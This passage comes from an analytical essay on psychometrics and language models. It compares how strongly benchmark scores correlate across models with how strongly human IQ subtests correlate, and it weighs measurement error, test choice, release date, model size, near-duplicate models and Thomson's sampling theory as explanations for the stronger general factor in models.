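| Krumdick and colleagues | April 2026 | 65 | 163 | First principal component | Almost 70% | 0.7* |
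| Krakauer | April 2026 | 19 | 5 | First principal component | 90% | 0.87* |
| Zhu | August 2026 | 96 | 12 | First principal component | 79.4% | 0.79 |

On this scale, the studies with larger samples and more varied tests give similar figures. Ilić and Gignac's share is 14 points lower than Zhu's, but their average correlation is only 0.06 lower. Across 17 benchmarks in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median correlation between models' rankings is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so similar content raises the correlation but isn't the main reason it is high.

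### The gap by each method

Ilić and Gignac compared their 66 percent with the usual human range of 40 to 50 percent, which suggests a gap of 16 to 26 points. But that range includes estimates from principal components and single common factors, while their figure comes from a model with a group factor. A similar model of human scores on the WISC-IV gives 38 percent, which widens the gap to 28 points.

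The table below matches each method with its human equivalent. The language model figures come from Ilić and Gignac, Haznitrama and colleagues, Krumdick and colleagues, and Zhu, converted to other methods where their published results allow it.

| Measure | Humans | Language models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | About 0.41 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.29–0.38 |
| First principal component, 10 to 12 tests | 46–47% | 72–79% | 25–33 points |
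| One common factor | 43% | 74–75% | 31–32 points |
| General factor, with group factors separated | 38% | 66% | 28 points |
| Omega hierarchical | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

The general factor's share of the variance is therefore about 30 percentage points higher in language models, regardless of method. Using Krakauer's result or Ilić's 2023 result would widen the gap to around 42 points, and using Burnell and colleagues' result would narrow it to about 14 points for a battery of twelve tests.

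Omega hierarchical differs much less between language models and humans. A person's total score on a Wechsler test already reflects mostly the general factor, so a language model's total can't reflect it much more. The large difference is in single tests. On average, 62 percent of the variance in a WISC-IV test comes from something other than the general factor, compared with 34 percent for a test in Ilić and Gignac's battery.

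## How test reliability and test choice affect the comparison

Differences in the tests may explain part of the gap between language models and humans. Human test scores contain more measurement error, which weakens every correlation, and human test batteries cover a wider range of abilities.

### What error does to a correlation

Suppose each score is a true score (the average a test-taker would get over many repetitions) plus random error. Reliability is the true scores' share of the variance, so a standardised test with a reliability of 0.8 has a true variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2. If the errors on two tests are unrelated, they add to the variance of each test but not to what the tests share. They therefore shrink the correlation:

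observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

The correction from the dispute over animal intelligence divides the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their true scores correlate at 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.48. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 recovers the 0.6.

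### How much of the gap is error

Ilić and Gignac put the usual correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, a little above the correlation of about 0.41 in the Wechsler samples. The manual for the WAIS-IV, a newer version of the adult Wechsler test, reports an average reliability of 0.88 for the subtests, but Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is closer to what testers achieve in practice. The median reliability of their twelve language model tests was 0.97.

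| Population | Observed correlation | Reliability | Corrected correlation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.75 | |
| Humans, reliability from the manual | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Humans, reliability in practice | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

With a human figure of 0.47, the gap is 0.26 before correction for measurement error, and the correction removes between a sixth and two fifths of it. With a human figure of 0.41, the gap is 0.32 before correction and 0.23 to 0.29 after. For measurement error alone to explain the gap at 0.47, human subtests would need a reliability of about 0.62, well below either estimate.

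Ilić and Gignac attribute much of the difference in reliability to length. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. A standard formula predicts what happens to a test's reliability when it becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability/(1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

A human subtest with a reliability of 0.78 would reach 0.97 if it were ten times as long. The higher reliability of the language model tests could therefore come entirely from their having more questions.

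As a check, Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, which had about 50 questions or fewer, and found an average correlation of 0.63. These tests have an average reliability of 0.87, almost the same as the figure in the WAIS-IV manual, but they correlate more strongly than human subtests do.

The published table also lets readers correct each of the fifteen correlations between these six tests for measurement error, using the two tests' reliabilities. The average rises from 0.65 (slightly above the 0.63 that Ilić and Gignac report) to 0.75, the same as for the full battery. Measurement error therefore seems to explain why the short tests correlate less strongly. But the lowest correlation, between two tests of elementary mathematics, rises only from 0.35 to 0.44, so measurement error doesn't explain why it is so low.

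The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimates are accurate. One knowledge test has 1,217 questions but a reported reliability of only 0.87, and it correlates at 0.99 with another whose reliability is 0.97. Correcting that correlation gives 1.08, which is impossible. Ilić and Gignac estimated the reliability of the knowledge tests from a few subtest scores instead of from individual questions, which probably made the 0.87 estimate too low.

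### Whether language models are really that consistent

The 0.97 measures internal consistency, or how consistently the questions within a test rank the models. It reflects error from the choice of questions but not error from anything that affects a whole sitting. Someone who has slept badly, for example, will do a little worse on every question, which leaves the questions consistent with one another. This kind of error can only be detected by testing the same people again on another day.

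A language model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, the answer format, and the random sampling that many models use to choose each word, although Ilić and Gignac argue that models have no moods or tiredness and process every text in the same way. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a test that involves opening boxes on a grid to find hidden tokens. On the easy image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

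Answer format also affected scores. The same researchers gave models 200 written pattern puzzles, first with eight options to choose from and then with a blank to fill in. GPT-5's score rose from 54 to 60.5 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to 38.5 percent and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 69 to 55.5 percent. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first.

If this kind of variation affects each test separately, a reliability of 0.97 is too high, but lowering it would widen the gap between language models and humans. In the token-finding test, differences between models accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the image scores, even though some models were very erratic. Using 0.88 as the reliability for both populations gives corrected correlations of 0.83 for language models and 0.53 for humans, a gap of 0.30, which is larger than the gap before any correction.

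An error that affects several tests at once has the opposite effect and raises the correlations between them. Most of Ilić and Gignac's tests share MMLU's multiple-choice format, so a model that handles that format badly could lose points on all of them. The correction can't remove the resulting increase in correlations because it assumes that errors on different tests are unrelated. Human test batteries have a similar problem when someone takes every test on one bad day.

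Internal consistency is therefore a poor counterpart to a person's day-to-day variation. A better comparison would test each model several times with different prompts and formats, using a different format for each test so that errors don't carry over.

### Animal tests are much noisier

The correction could make a much larger difference in animals, where Woodley of Menie and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to error. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of tasks in which an animal must hold back an impulsive response, notes that unreliable tasks can correlate weakly even when they measure the same ability.

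*The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on how noisy the tasks are. The researchers combined 44 studies of 25 species, mostly using data that nobody had analysed for this purpose. They measured repeatability, which is the fraction of the variance in repeated scores that comes from differences between individuals rather than variation within them. It is 1 if every animal gets the same score each time and different animals get different scores.

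Average repeatability was 0.15 for the same task given at different times, or 0.28 after adjusting for test order and the animals' age and sex. It was between 0.20 and 0.27 for different tasks meant to measure the same ability. The table uses these figures to correct the average correlation of 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found between animal tasks.

| Estimate used as the reliability | Repeatability | Corrected correlation |
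|---|---|---|
| Same task, unadjusted | 0.15 | 1.23 (impossible) |
| Same task, adjusted for order, age and sex | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Same task, 7 to 80 repetitions | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Same task, 2 or 3 repetitions | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Different tasks for the same ability | 0.20–0.27 | 0.69–0.93 |

The corrected figure could be close to the uncorrected human one, above the corrected figure for language models, or impossible. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the 0.185. Correcting the lower bound of Poirier and colleagues' confidence interval, 0.087, with a repeatability of 0.42 gives only 0.21. The correction shows only that noise could be hiding a strong general factor in animals.

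Repeatability also differs from reliability because testing an animal can change it. An animal that has solved a task once may remember the answer, so the second test may measure memory as well as learning. After many repetitions, most animals reach about the same level, so the differences between them shrink. Cauchoix and colleagues suggest that this is why repeatability was lower in studies with more repetitions. Hunger, stress and other changes between sessions lower it further. In each case, repeatability understates how precisely the task measured the animal the first time, which makes the correction too large.

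Other influences raise repeatability without making a task a better measure of cognition. A bold or strong animal may do well every time for reasons unrelated to learning. Published repeatability estimates for different tasks measuring the same ability were also higher than those Cauchoix and colleagues calculated from raw data, which suggests researchers may be more likely to publish high values.

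In the last row of the table, animals' scores on tasks meant to measure the same ability agree at only 0.20 to 0.27, barely more than the 0.185 for cognitive tasks in general. This could be because animal abilities are fairly general and the tasks are noisy, or because the tasks researchers group together don't measure the same ability. The two figures come from different collections of studies, so the comparison is rough.

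Combining tasks should make scores more reliable, because errors partly cancel in a total. *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* retested about 30 animals over three years. A general score was repeatable, as were associative learning and reversal learning, but the repeatability of spatial memory and inhibitory control was not statistically significant.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

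Whether a study finds a general factor can depend on which tasks it includes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* tested 31 pheasant chicks on nine tasks, which included learning colours, reaching around a transparent barrier and catching a mealworm attached to the moving hand of a clock. It found no significant general factor across all nine. When it analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 gave a significant factor, which accounted for 28 to 35 percent of the variance, so a study that had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

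Most human batteries include verbal, spatial, memory and speed tests. Ilić and Gignac's battery has no tests of spatial ability, memory or speed, and they accept that this probably inflated their general factor somewhat. This was one reason they called the factor "artificial general ability" instead of artificial general intelligence.

Even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 with one another, below the 0.73 for language models. This is a useful check, but correcting for measurement error weakens it. The midpoint, 0.575, rises to 0.65 with the manual's reliability and 0.74 with the lower one, compared with 0.75 for language models. With a human battery this narrow, the gap would therefore be 0.02 to 0.10. The comparison probably overcorrects for test choice, since five of the twelve language model tests are mathematical and only the rest are mainly verbal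 or factual.

Several of the language model tests also overlap almost completely. If we keep only one of the three knowledge tests, one of the two history tests, and one of HellaSwag and Winogrande, the eight remaining tests have an average correlation of about 0.66.

This kind of overlap is common. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) note that Google's report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model for robots, gives results on four separate tests of pointing to a location in an image. They argue that developers introduce benchmarks assuming, without checking, that each one measures something new.

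Human batteries may also favour a general factor. The pheasant researchers warn that test developers who assume a general factor may include only tests that are sensitive to it. Human tests chosen without that assumption could correlate less strongly with one another than the Wechsler tests do, which would widen the gap.

### Batteries with images

Navasardyan and Davtyan provide the clearest evidence that the first factor's share can fall. They collected scores for 51 models on twelve tests of the vision and spatial reasoning a robot needs, such as judging depth, pointing to free space on a table, and answering questions about a video of a walk through a building. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, but they averaged only 0.49, and the first principal component accounted for 55 percent of the variance. Both results are close to the human figures of 0.47 and 47 percent.

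The weaker factor still reflects general ability. Its first component had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the first component of nine general benchmarks that the researchers had left out of the main analysis. When they removed the part of each visual score that general performance predicted, the average correlation fell by about half, to 0.25. Visual tests therefore appear to depend on the same general factor as text tests, but also on much else. BLINK, which tests perception across several images, had almost no correlation with the video test.

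Noise could explain some of this. Navasardyan and Davtyan warn that a benchmark can look distinct simply because its scores are unreliable, and their scores came from many developers' reports as well as their own runs. The number of questions is unlikely to be the main problem. One of the shortest tests has 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points for a typical model. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so this error makes up about a tenth of the variance in scores. If every test had a reliability of 0.9, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be 0.54. Differences in how developers ran the tests could add more error, but nobody measured them.

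The choice of models may matter too, since developers built about a third of the 51 specifically for robots or spatial tasks.

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) adapted human tests of visual cognition for language models that can process images. Models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.81 with their scores on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with pictures, but had low correlations with their scores on a test of spatial reasoning and a test of reading text in images.

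Haznitrama and colleagues combined their token-finding test with the pattern puzzles and a card-sorting test whose hidden rule keeps changing. Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. But the image version of the pattern puzzles, modelled on a classic test of human reasoning, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles may be more closely related to general ability than they appear.

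### Batteries with agent tasks

Agent tasks, such as repairing software or booking a flight for a customer, require a model to act over many steps. Researchers disagree about how closely scores on these tasks correlate with scores on ordinary benchmarks. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests should predict agent performance because both depend on abilities such as planning and writing code. But *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between four agent benchmarks and standard tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

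*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found weak correlations, in this case between agent tasks and tests of reading long documents. It used only ten models, and it correlated the "absolute performance differences" between pairs of models instead of the models' scores. If this means the researchers ignored which model in each pair did better, the method would make a strong relationship look weak. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.73 would appear as about 0.49, and one of 0.5 as about 0.22.

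In the larger study, however, Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed 156 models and found that the agent benchmarks Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench loaded on the general factor about as highly as MMLU-Pro. Adding agent tasks to a text battery therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the general factor. A small set of models with similar overall ability could easily produce the weak correlations in the other studies.

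The same caution applies to Krakauer's finding that HumanEval, a programming test, correlates at 0.04 with MMLU-Pro. Some of the correlations in that analysis were calculated from as few as five models. Across Haznitrama and colleagues' 156 models, the loadings imply a correlation of 0.76 between MMLU-Pro and a different programming test, LiveCodeBench.

### What a mixed battery would give

Epoch AI analysed a battery of agent, vision, programming and mathematics benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance, again close to the human figure. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models, which could have raised or lowered this share.

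The other results allow a rough independent estimate. Suppose a battery has six text benchmarks that correlate at 0.75 with one another and six visual ones that correlate at 0.49. If only general ability connects the two groups, and their general factors correlate at 0.95, then a text test and a visual test will correlate at

√0.75 × √0.49 × 0.95 = 0.58

The average correlation across all twelve tests would be 0.60, and the first principal component would account for 63 percent of the variance. That is 16 percentage points above the human figure, compared with 25 to 33 points for the mainly text-based batteries.

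Correcting for measurement error would narrow the gap further. If the twelve tests had an average reliability of 0.95, their corrected correlation would be about 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for humans. This estimate depends heavily on the 51 models in Navasardyan and Davtyan's study, but it suggests that test reliability and test choice together could account for more than half of the original gap.

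## How the mix of models affects the comparison

A human test sample usually consists of adults, or of children scored against others of the same age. Samples of language models are far more mixed. Krakauer's data run from GPT-2, released in 2019, to models from late 2025. The newer Open LLM Leaderboard that Kearns used covers models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so analyzing them together with older and smaller ones raises the correlations between all the tests.

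### A trend that every test shares

Suppose progress over time improves scores on every benchmark, and this shared trend accounts for a share b of the variance in each test. Any two tests have the whole trend in common, and what is left of their scores correlates at w, the correlation among models of the same generation. In the pooled table, the tests therefore correlate at

pooled correlation = b + (1 − b)w

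This is the rule for pooling different species, in the case where the species averages correlate perfectly.

If the correlation between tests within a generation (w) is 0.45, a typical human value, and half the variance in scores lies between generations (b = 0.5), the pooled correlation is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. With twelve tests, the first principal component would account for 75 percent of the variance in the pooled table but only 50 percent within a generation. That value of b isn't extreme. A sample split evenly between old and new models reaches it when the new models score two within-generation standard deviations higher on average.

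A mixed sample of models could therefore produce the whole gap between language models and humans, even if abilities were no more closely related in models than in people. To raise the correlation from the Wechsler figure of 0.41 to the language models' 0.73, the trend would have to account for 54 percent of the variance in each test.

The formula assumes that the trend is equally strong in every test. If it accounts for b₁ of the variance in one test and b₂ in another, the pooled correlation is

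√(b₁b₂) + √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)) × w

With shares of 0.8 and 0.1 and w still at 0.45, the two tests would correlate at 0.47. They would correlate at 0.70 if each had the average share, 0.45. A trend therefore raises correlations much less when it affects tests unevenly than when it affects them equally.

Scores rise with release date more consistently on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports Kendall correlations between release date and score, which compare the number of model pairs in which the newer model scores higher with the number in which it scores lower. The correlations range from 0.94 on cybersecurity challenges to 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, and 0.07 on HealthBench, which covers medical conversations. Several of the values are exact fifteenths, as they would be with only six models, which form 15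 pairs, so the individual figures are rough.

### Removing the release date

Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from progress over time. For each of the five main benchmarks, he fitted a straight line of score against release date for the 19 models with complete results, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for the least variance on GSM8K (school maths problems), at 47 percent, and the most on GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions), at 72 percent. Scores rose slowest on MMLU, by 9 percentage points a year, and fastest on MATH (competition problems), by 34.

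Removing the trend lowered the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept only the first component. For 22 models tested on a battery without GPQA Diamond, the share also fell, from 93 to 81 percent.

The mixing formula fits these results well. If b is 0.6, near the middle of the range for the five benchmarks, and w is 0.71, the pooled correlation should be 0.88. The first component's original 90 percent share of the variance implies the same figure. (Krakauer gives an average of 0.82 before the correction, but for a different set of eight benchmarks.) If scores within one generation of models had correlated at only 0.41, as human test scores do, the pooled correlation would have been 0.76 and the first component would have accounted for 81 percent of the variance.

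Release date explains about a third of the gap. Five human tests that correlate at 0.41 would have a first component that explains 53 percent of the variance. Correcting for release date reduces the gap from 37 points to 24.

Zhu made the same adjustment with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in scores on the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop.

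The average correlation gives a steadier estimate. If the general factor accounts for 79 percent of the variance in a typical benchmark, and release date accounts for half the variance in that factor, then release date accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in the benchmark (b ≈ 0.40). The correlation between benchmarks among models of the same date would be (0.79 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.65. This is a little below Krakauer's 0.71, from a sample five times as large.

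### What a straight line leaves in

Detrending compares each model's score with the score expected for its release date, but models released on the same day can differ greatly. Anthropic released Claude 3 in three versions, from the most capable, Opus, to the cheapest, Haiku. Large models tend to score above the expected level on every benchmark and small ones below it, so differences in size still raise the correlations after detrending.

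A straight line also fits some of the progress badly. Krakauer found that the best scores to date on MMLU and GPQA Diamond followed S-shaped curves, rising quickly and then levelling off near the top. When several benchmarks bend at the same time, a straight line will be too high or too low for all of them at once, which will make the errors correlate. Bends at different times can weaken the correlations instead.

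The correction can also remove too much. As Zhu notes, newer models have better training data and methods, so the part of their scores that tracks release date includes real improvement. If that improvement is in general ability, removing the trend removes part of the general factor. The correction is still right for a comparison with age-matched children, because scoring children against others of their own age also removes real growth in ability.

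### Results by period

Krakauer also split the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
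| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The eigenvalues of four standardised tests should add up to 4, but the published ones add up to more. Krakauer probably divided by the number of models, n, when standardising the scores and by n − 1 when calculating the correlations. This makes every eigenvalue too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), which matters most in the smallest samples, but it doesn't affect the percentages. After rescaling, only the last period has a second eigenvalue above 1, the usual rough threshold for a second factor.

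Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 80 to 64 percent as a decline in the general factor, and links it to the arrival of reasoning models. The last figure can't support this because it comes from only four models. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. With four unrelated tests, it would account for more than half on average. In Krakauer's shuffled data for seven models, the first component's share exceeded 64 percent one time in twenty. The average correlation of 0.43 looks similar to the human figure, but with four models the 95 percent confidence interval for a single correlation of that size runs from about −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second factor in this period is only descriptive.

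The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. With GPQA Diamond added to the battery, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that this drop must reflect a real divergence between models, because those within a period are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for the trend to affect the result. He suggests that developers stopped sharing a single approach, building ever larger networks, and began to specialise in programming, reasoning or tool use.

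The period with the higher share lasted thirteen months and the next one only six. At the rate of progress on MATH, scores would rise about 37 percentage points in thirteen months, so this improvement could have raised the earlier share considerably. Ceilings may have lowered the later share, since leading models were approaching full marks on some of these tests by 2024 and had less room to differ. The difference could also be due to chance, because single correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 aren't reliably different in samples of this size.

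Krakauer's other evidence for a change has similar limits. He added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. A test for change points found a break in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004, but each step reuses all the models from the step before, and ordinary tests for change don't allow for that overlap. On the five-benchmark battery, the direction of the first component (the relative weights of the tests) turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned it by 5.6 degrees, so this one unusual model may be responsible for the shift. On the four-benchmark battery, the direction never turned by more than 0.6 degrees.

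Pooling models from different periods makes the general factor appear stronger. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models, the first component accounted for 93 percent of the variance, more than in any single period. That share implies a correlation of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.74 within periods, weighted by the number of models. Removing the straight-line trend from the same 22 models lowers the correlation to 0.75, almost the same as the within-period average.

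### Clusters beneath the general factor

Krakauer removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models and looked for patterns in what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which he calls a reasoning cluster, still correlated at 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval, which he calls an execution cluster, correlated at 0.53. MMLU belonged to neither cluster. Correlations between the two clusters were strongly negative, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

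Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing a first component produces negative correlations automatically, so these are not in themselves evidence of the trade-offs Krakauer infers, in which models that gain in one ability lose in another. The component's weights are nearly equal here, so whatever is left over must add up to about zero for each model. A model that is above its expected level on some tests therefore has to be below it on others. If the leftover parts have similar variances, the average correlation between p tests will be −1/(p − 1). For five tests that is −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

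The two clusters have better support than the trade-offs because they also appear in the detrended scores, which don't have this problem. In those scores, GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. Difficulty could explain this pattern just as well as reasoning and execution could, because GSM8K mainly separates weak models from average ones, while GPQA Diamond mainly separates average models from strong ones. The clusters also weren't fully stable. With each period's first component removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.92 between March 2023 and March 2024 but at 0.13 in the next period.

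### Removing differences in size

Release date can't be the main source of mixing in Ilić and Gignac's data. They used each model's leaderboard submission date as a rough guide to its age, and the middle half of the 2,415 models they had at that stage were submitted within 99 days of one another. Their models differed greatly in size, though, from about 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion.

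Kearns measured the effect of size directly, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles and reasoning problems. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for guessing at the bottom and a ceiling at the top. Size accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Removing the effect of size lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. It also lowered the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62 to 49 percent of its maximum of 19.

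If nineteen human tests correlated at 0.41, their first component would explain 44 percent of the variance. Removing the effect of size therefore shrinks the gap in this dataset from about 18 percentage points to 5. The mixing formula fits again, because a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies a b of 0.31, near the middle of the range Kearns found.

This is the strongest evidence that mixing could explain most of the gap, but the tasks may have made it look stronger than it is. Eight of the nineteen tasks offer only two answers, so a model that guesses scores about 50 percent. Weak models would then differ mainly by luck on these tasks, which lowers correlations both before and after the correction. All the tasks also come from one benchmark, and the starting correlation of 0.64 was lower than in most other studies.

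The effect is probably smaller in the 591-model study. Ilić and Gignac found a rank correlation of 0.62 between a model's size and its score on the general factor, so size accounts for about 38 percent of the variance in that factor. The factor accounts for 66 percent of the variance in a typical test, and multiplying the two shares gives a b of about 0.25. Among models of equal size, the tests would correlate at about (0.73 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.64. This estimate leaves out any effect of size through the separate knowledge and reading factor, and parameter counts don't capture differences in training data.

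Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, also found a close link between size and the general factor. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and attributed about 40 percent of the variance in scores to differences linked to size. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how stable the relationship with size was, the general factor scored 0.97, while the factors specific to single benchmarks scored between 0.05 and 0.57.

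### Near-copies and shared base models

The Open LLM Leaderboard lists adaptations of shared base models, including fine-tunes (existing models with some further training), merges of several models, and quantizations, which store the same parameters less precisely to save memory. Counting them all as independent cases is a problem that Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication.

Adding copies of models to a sample doesn't always strengthen the general factor. If a table contains ten exact copies of each of ten models, the correlations are the same as for the original ten. But the sample looks ten times as large, so confidence intervals will be too narrow and parallel analysis will set its threshold too low. The correlations change when some models have more copies than others. For example, if a table consisted mostly of variants of one strong model and one weak model, nearly all the variance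 would be between the two families. If the strong model was better at everything, all the tests would correlate highly with one another, even though the table would contain little more information than two models do.

Hardy and colleagues estimated that the contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9 percent of the total variance in scores, compared with 4 percent for the model's architecture. That total includes variance from differences in benchmark difficulty, which has no effect on correlations between models. Excluding it raises the contributor's share to about 15 percent. This share reflects differences in training recipes and data as well as near-copies, so it doesn't directly measure duplication.

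Ilić and Gignac tried to remove the duplicates in stages:

| Step | Models left |
|---|---|
| Original download, March 2024 | 3,862 |
| After a clustering program removed nearly identical models | 2,680 |
| After removing models no longer on the site and one duplicate name | 2,415 |
| Alternative A: after judging names and sizes by eye | 1,599 |
| Alternative B: after removing models with similar names and the same size | 591 |

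The samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models reportedly gave highly similar results. This is good evidence that the strong general factor doesn't come from counting obvious copies as separate models.

Alternative B is weaker evidence about shared base models, because names are a poor guide to ancestry. It treated two models of the same size as too similar if 20 or fewer single-character changes would turn one name into the other. Any two names of up to 20 characters meet that test, even if the models are unrelated. Two fine-tunes of the same base model can also pass as distinct if their names are long and different. The rule thins out common sizes, such as 7 billion parameters, more than rare ones, so it may have made the remaining sample more varied in size. A better check would use records of each model's base model to keep one model from each family.

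Zhu's data contain a different kind of near-copy, the same model at several reasoning settings. Keeping one setting per model raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. It also increased the drop in that share after adjusting for date, from 14.9 to 24.1 points. Such large changes from removing only seven of the 96 rows suggest that the measure is unstable, because it depends on how the analysis divides the variance among three factors when the data support only one. The changes are therefore poor evidence that near-copies weaken the general factor.

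### How much of the gap remains

The table compares the average correlations before and after removing date or size. The average correlation in humans is about 0.41. An asterisk marks estimates from the mixing formula, and the values of b for Krakauer and Kearns are inferred from the fall in their correlations.

| Study | Removed | Share of each test's variance, b | Correlation before | Correlation after |
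|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | 0.40* | 0.79 | 0.65* |
| Ilić and Gignac, 591 models | Size | 0.25* | 0.73 | 0.64* |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Size | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The correction removes between a quarter and two fifths of the gap in the first three studies and about 70 percent of it in Kearns's. In none of these cases does it adjust for date and size together. Zhu tried this with 58 models, using training computation as the measure of scale, and the share of common variance fell by only 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 for date alone. The instability of the measure is a more likely reason for the smaller drop than the overlap between date and computation. Newer models tend to use more computation, but that alone would not make the joint drop smaller.

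Whether to adjust for model size depends on the comparison. Human studies adjust for age but not for brain size or years of schooling, so removing every difference in scale holds models to a stricter standard than people. Adjusting for release date is closer to how psychologists adjust for age.

The choice of tests and the mix of models could together account for nearly all of the gap. A battery of half text and half visual tests would have an average correlation of about 0.60, according to the earlier estimate. If release date accounted for half of the general factor in that battery too, b would be 0.30, and models released at the same time would correlate at (0.60 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.43. That is almost the same as the human figure, but this calculation combines results from different sets of models. A direct test would be to give a varied battery to several dozen models of similar size,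 from different families, released within a few months of each other.

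## What could cause a stronger general factor in language models

Mixing models of different sizes and release dates strengthens the general factor, but that doesn't explain why a larger or newer model tends to be better at almost everything. Psychologists have four main explanations for why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Each suggests a different cause in language models, but any of these causes could produce correlations as high as those between benchmarks.

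### A single ability

Spearman and Jensen held that test scores correlate because people differ in one underlying ability, which they use on every test. As Krakauer recounts, Spearman thought of it as mental energy, while Jensen linked it to processing speed or neural efficiency.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) raise a basic objection to this account in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on where g comes from, how it develops or how it works in the brain.

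### Many small processes

Thomson's rival account, dating from *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), replaces the single ability with overlapping samples of many small processes he called bonds.

Suppose there are N independent processes, each with a variance of 1, and each test draws at random on a fraction f of them. A score is the sum of the processes that the test uses, so its variance is fN. Two tests have about f × f × N processes in common, and only these make the two scores vary together. Therefore

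correlation = f²N/fN = f

If there are 1,000 processes and each test uses a fraction f = 0.47 of them, each test uses 470 and any two tests share about 221, so they correlate at 0.47, about the human figure. With f = 0.73, each test uses 730, two tests share about 533, and the correlation is 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's data. The stronger general factor in models could therefore arise just because benchmarks use a larger fraction of a model's processes than human tests use of a person's. After the earlier correction for measurement error, the fractions would be 0.53 to 0.60 for people and 0.75 for models.

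Neither case involves a general ability. If twelve tests each use a fraction f = 0.47 of the 1,000 processes, the expected number of processes that all twelve use is 1,000 × 0.47¹², or about 0.1. With f = 0.73 it is about 23, but those processes together account for only 3 percent of the variance in each test.

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that if two tests draw on different fractions, their correlation is the square root of the product of those fractions. This matches the product rule for a single common factor, so random sampling reproduces the pattern that Spearman took as evidence for a single ability.

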